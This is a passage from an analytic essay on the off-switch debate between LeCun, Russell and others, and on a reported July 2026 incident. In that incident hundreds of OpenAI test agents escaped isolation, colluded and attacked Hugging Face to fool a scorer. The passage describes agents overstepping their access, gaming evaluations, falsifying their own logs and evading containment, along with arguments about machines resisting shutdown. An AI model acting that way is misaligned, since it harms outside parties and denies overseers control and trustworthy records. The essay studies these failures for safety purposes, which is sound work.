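4. Since 1 is greater than 1 − *p*, the plan with the highest reward includes pressing the button.

In the simplest case of instrumental convergence, a robot sent to fetch coffee keeps itself switched on only because it cannot deliver the coffee otherwise. The robot feels no fear or hatred, and its survival is just a subgoal of its task.

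Zador asked why disabling the person would be the best plan, since people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. LeCun said that engineers would add safeguards to the objective. Both objections can be added to the example. If pressing the button leads people to stop the robot with probability *r*, and designers subtract a penalty *d* for pressing it, the average reward for pressing is 1 − *r* − *d*. The robot gains by pressing only if *r* + *d* is less than *p*. If *p*, the risk of shutdown, is 1 per cent, a 2 per cent risk of retaliation is enough to deter the robot, and so is any penalty above 0.01.

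So the example shows that a goal gives a machine one reason to avoid shutdown, but other reasons can outweigh it. It is less clear how reliably they would. The risk of retaliation falls as a machine gets better at avoiding it. A penalty applies only to the actions that designers thought of, and a robot forbidden to press the button might still lock the kitchen door or talk the person into leaving. Richard Mallah, another participant, doubted that anyone could list all the necessary exceptions, and he expected companies to sell the machines before they were safe enough.

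LeCun also replied to Russell that once the coffee arrives, the robot has no reason to stay on, and its owner can switch it off. That is true of a task with a clear end, but not of an instruction to make as much money as possible on the stock market, an example given by another participant, Elliot Olds. LeCun added that any machine is open to physical attack, as a person is to a virus. He claimed that a second machine with similar computing power, built only to neutralise a dangerous one, would win every time, because specialised machines always beat general ones. Russell found the idea of armed protector robots frightening, and Bengio understood him to mean that their objectives could be wrong too.

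LeCun's most important safeguard was a way to add new terms to a machine's objective after the machine had gone wrong. Many people who fear superintelligence expect a machine to resist this, because once its goal changes it will no longer pursue the old one. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that abandoning a goal is not irrational, because an agent is irrational only if it fails to take the means to a goal it still has. If this is correct, a rational machine need not resist a change of objective. The argument does not cover shutdown, since the coffee robot still has its goal when someone turns it off. Training could also produce a machine that protects its goals whether or not that is rational.

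Russell's own remedy is to leave the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot estimates that a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth minus 10. If it goes ahead, the average result is 2. If it lets her switch it off, and she does so only when the plan is bad, the average is 6, so the robot serves her better by allowing shutdown. But this depends on her judgement. If she stopped plans at random half the time, the average would be 1, and the robot would do better to ignore her. A machine with much more knowledge than its owner might conclude too often that it should ignore her.

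Rodney Brooks has objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell agrees that it might understand, but doesn't think this would stop it, because the machine ranks plans by its objective, and harms that the objective omits do not count against a plan.

Disabling one person is still far short of taking over the world. Zador thought that killing everyone would almost never be a machine's best plan, and that a machine with unlimited power could simply put an impenetrable barrier round its off switch. Russell replied that he was also trying to avoid a machine nobody could switch off. Zador's point was an important concession, because people who could never turn off a powerful machine would have lost control of it even if it killed no one. *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* judges that LeCun and Zador sometimes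 made good points, but that the discussion was confused and changed few minds.

LeCun also argued that the dispute was premature, because essentially no AI system was autonomous. Engineers trained a system, which then carried out its task and could not depart from its original behaviour. That description was reasonable in 2019 but no longer was by July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

That month OpenAI tested how well tens of thousands of agents could attack software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* reports that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were unintentionally impossible to solve as instructed.

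*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examines what happened from 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Their main purpose was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

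The agents were clearly autonomous, since no person directed any of this. One agent handed out about a tenth of the assignments on the message board while it was active, and other agents passed work on. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions over several days, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*.

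The agents were not superintelligent. Within hours they had found a way to produce correct answers, but they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to get around the imagined check. They sometimes duplicated one another's work or came into conflict, and they had still not found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access. Hugging Face had used an openly available AI model to defend itself. This supports LeCun's view that machines can help protect people from other machines, but not his claim that the specialised machine always wins.

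The investigation has limits. The three researchers had six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove confidential details. They left most of the reading to AI agents, and SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes them as admitting that these agents' judgement was significantly worse than that of human researchers. They did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents under investigation would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

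### What the agents had been asked to do

In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said he was not worried by the year's incidents and called them "totally preventable". In his view, the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do", and OpenAI had put them in leaky, badly designed enclosures. He thought many AI companies lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

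He was right about the enclosures, since agents that were meant to be isolated got out. His description of the task is harder to accept, because OpenAI had asked for solutions to particular problems, not for an attack on another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

LeCun may have meant that the agents pursued the passing marks they had learned to seek. Social Europe supports this interpretation. Training had already reinforced similar behaviour in agents, and they rebuilt their means of communication after OpenAI had wiped it. If so, the agents pursued a stated objective by means that the people who set it did not want, which is what Russell had warned about. Taking LeCun's claim that they did as asked more literally makes the case more like that of the coffee robot.

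The attack also partly supports Zador and LeCun. The investigators did not report a drive to survive or dominate. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gain information for the others, which a creature with a strong survival instinct would rarely do. Russell's argument is consistent with this, because his robot preserves itself only as a means to its goal. But his argument does not explain why an agent would sacrifice its own score to help others. Wijk and colleagues think the agents had a general inclination to help their "peers", so they were not simply each maximising a single reward.

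Brooks expected that a machine able to cause such trouble would understand it. If he meant that understanding would prevent the trouble, the evidence counts more clearly against him. Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part, while a minority refused.

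Ng regards the faults behind the attack as engineering problems. In his October talk he compared AI to a hammer, which nobody blames when someone dents a wall with it, and he warned that companies have an incentive to say "my rogue AI did it". He is right that OpenAI should answer for what its agents did. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, also blamed mistakes by engineers, but he called the attacker "something quite autonomous". A hammer cannot act on its own, so Ng's comparison leaves out the possibility that a company is responsible for an AI it does not control. The owner of a dog that escapes and bites someone is liable for the injury, even though he was not controlling the dog at the time.

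Social Europe published a more philosophical version of Ng's argument, which describes the attack as "obedience, not rebellion" because the agents did not originate any goals of their own. That may be a good reason to deny that they have agency in the full human sense. It is less reassuring about danger, because the harm to Hugging Face did not depend on where the goal came from.

People's language can also exaggerate what happened. Dwarkesh Patel described a succession of secret AI "civilizations" at OpenAI. In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) endorsed an objection by Anil Seth, who studies consciousness. Seth accepted that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that companies needed much better testing and containment, but he thought Patel's human terms misled readers. Words such as "refused" and "recognised" conveniently describe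 what the agents wrote and did, but do not show that the agents experienced anything.

### Whether the repairs will keep working

In several respects the attack was the kind of accident that aviation learned from. The damage was limited, Hugging Face could shut the agents out, and OpenAI had records for investigators to study. OpenAI later found a related fault in GPT-6.1 Astra during testing and shelved the model's planned release. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. It blamed a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner that had left the model with internet access. That fault looks even more like the ordinary engineering problem Ng describes.

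The records are open to doubt because the agents, unlike the Comet's fuselage, could alter the evidence about themselves. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent falsified small parts of it. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, because their target was the automatic scorer. The tampering the investigators found was also small and easy to spot, though they could not rule out having missed subtler cases.

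People were slow to understand the scale of the incident. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and Social Europe reports that the company discovered this largely by accident. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the public account involved only one or two agents attacking Hugging Face until the investigators published their findings in late August. Ng's argument that governments can switch off servers depends on governments learning about such incidents sooner.

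Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, took the more worried view. Writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, she called the attack "a major warning shot" and added that it might be the last. It could be the last if more capable agents learned to conceal such behaviour, or if the next failure did far more damage. The July evidence does not show that either will happen. Companies might instead train agents to stay within their instructions, and greater ability could help an agent understand what people want. The attack also does not show that a superintelligence is possible or near.

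An AI system can escape the environment meant to contain it and harm others without being an AGI. Even if LeCun is right that language models will never become AGI, companies would still have to control the agents built from them.

Ng's reading and Russell's lead to different expectations about what happens after the repairs. If weak enclosures were the whole problem, better ones should end the break-ins, almost regardless of what the agents inside were trying to do. If the objectives were also at fault, agents in better enclosures would keep looking for ways round their instructions. Companies should therefore publish how often agents try to exceed their authority, as well as how often they succeed. If successful break-ins fell but attempts did not, that would show that the enclosures had improved. If attempts also fell as models became more capable, and outside investigators could confirm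 that the agents were not merely hiding them, Ng's comparison with aviation would look much stronger.
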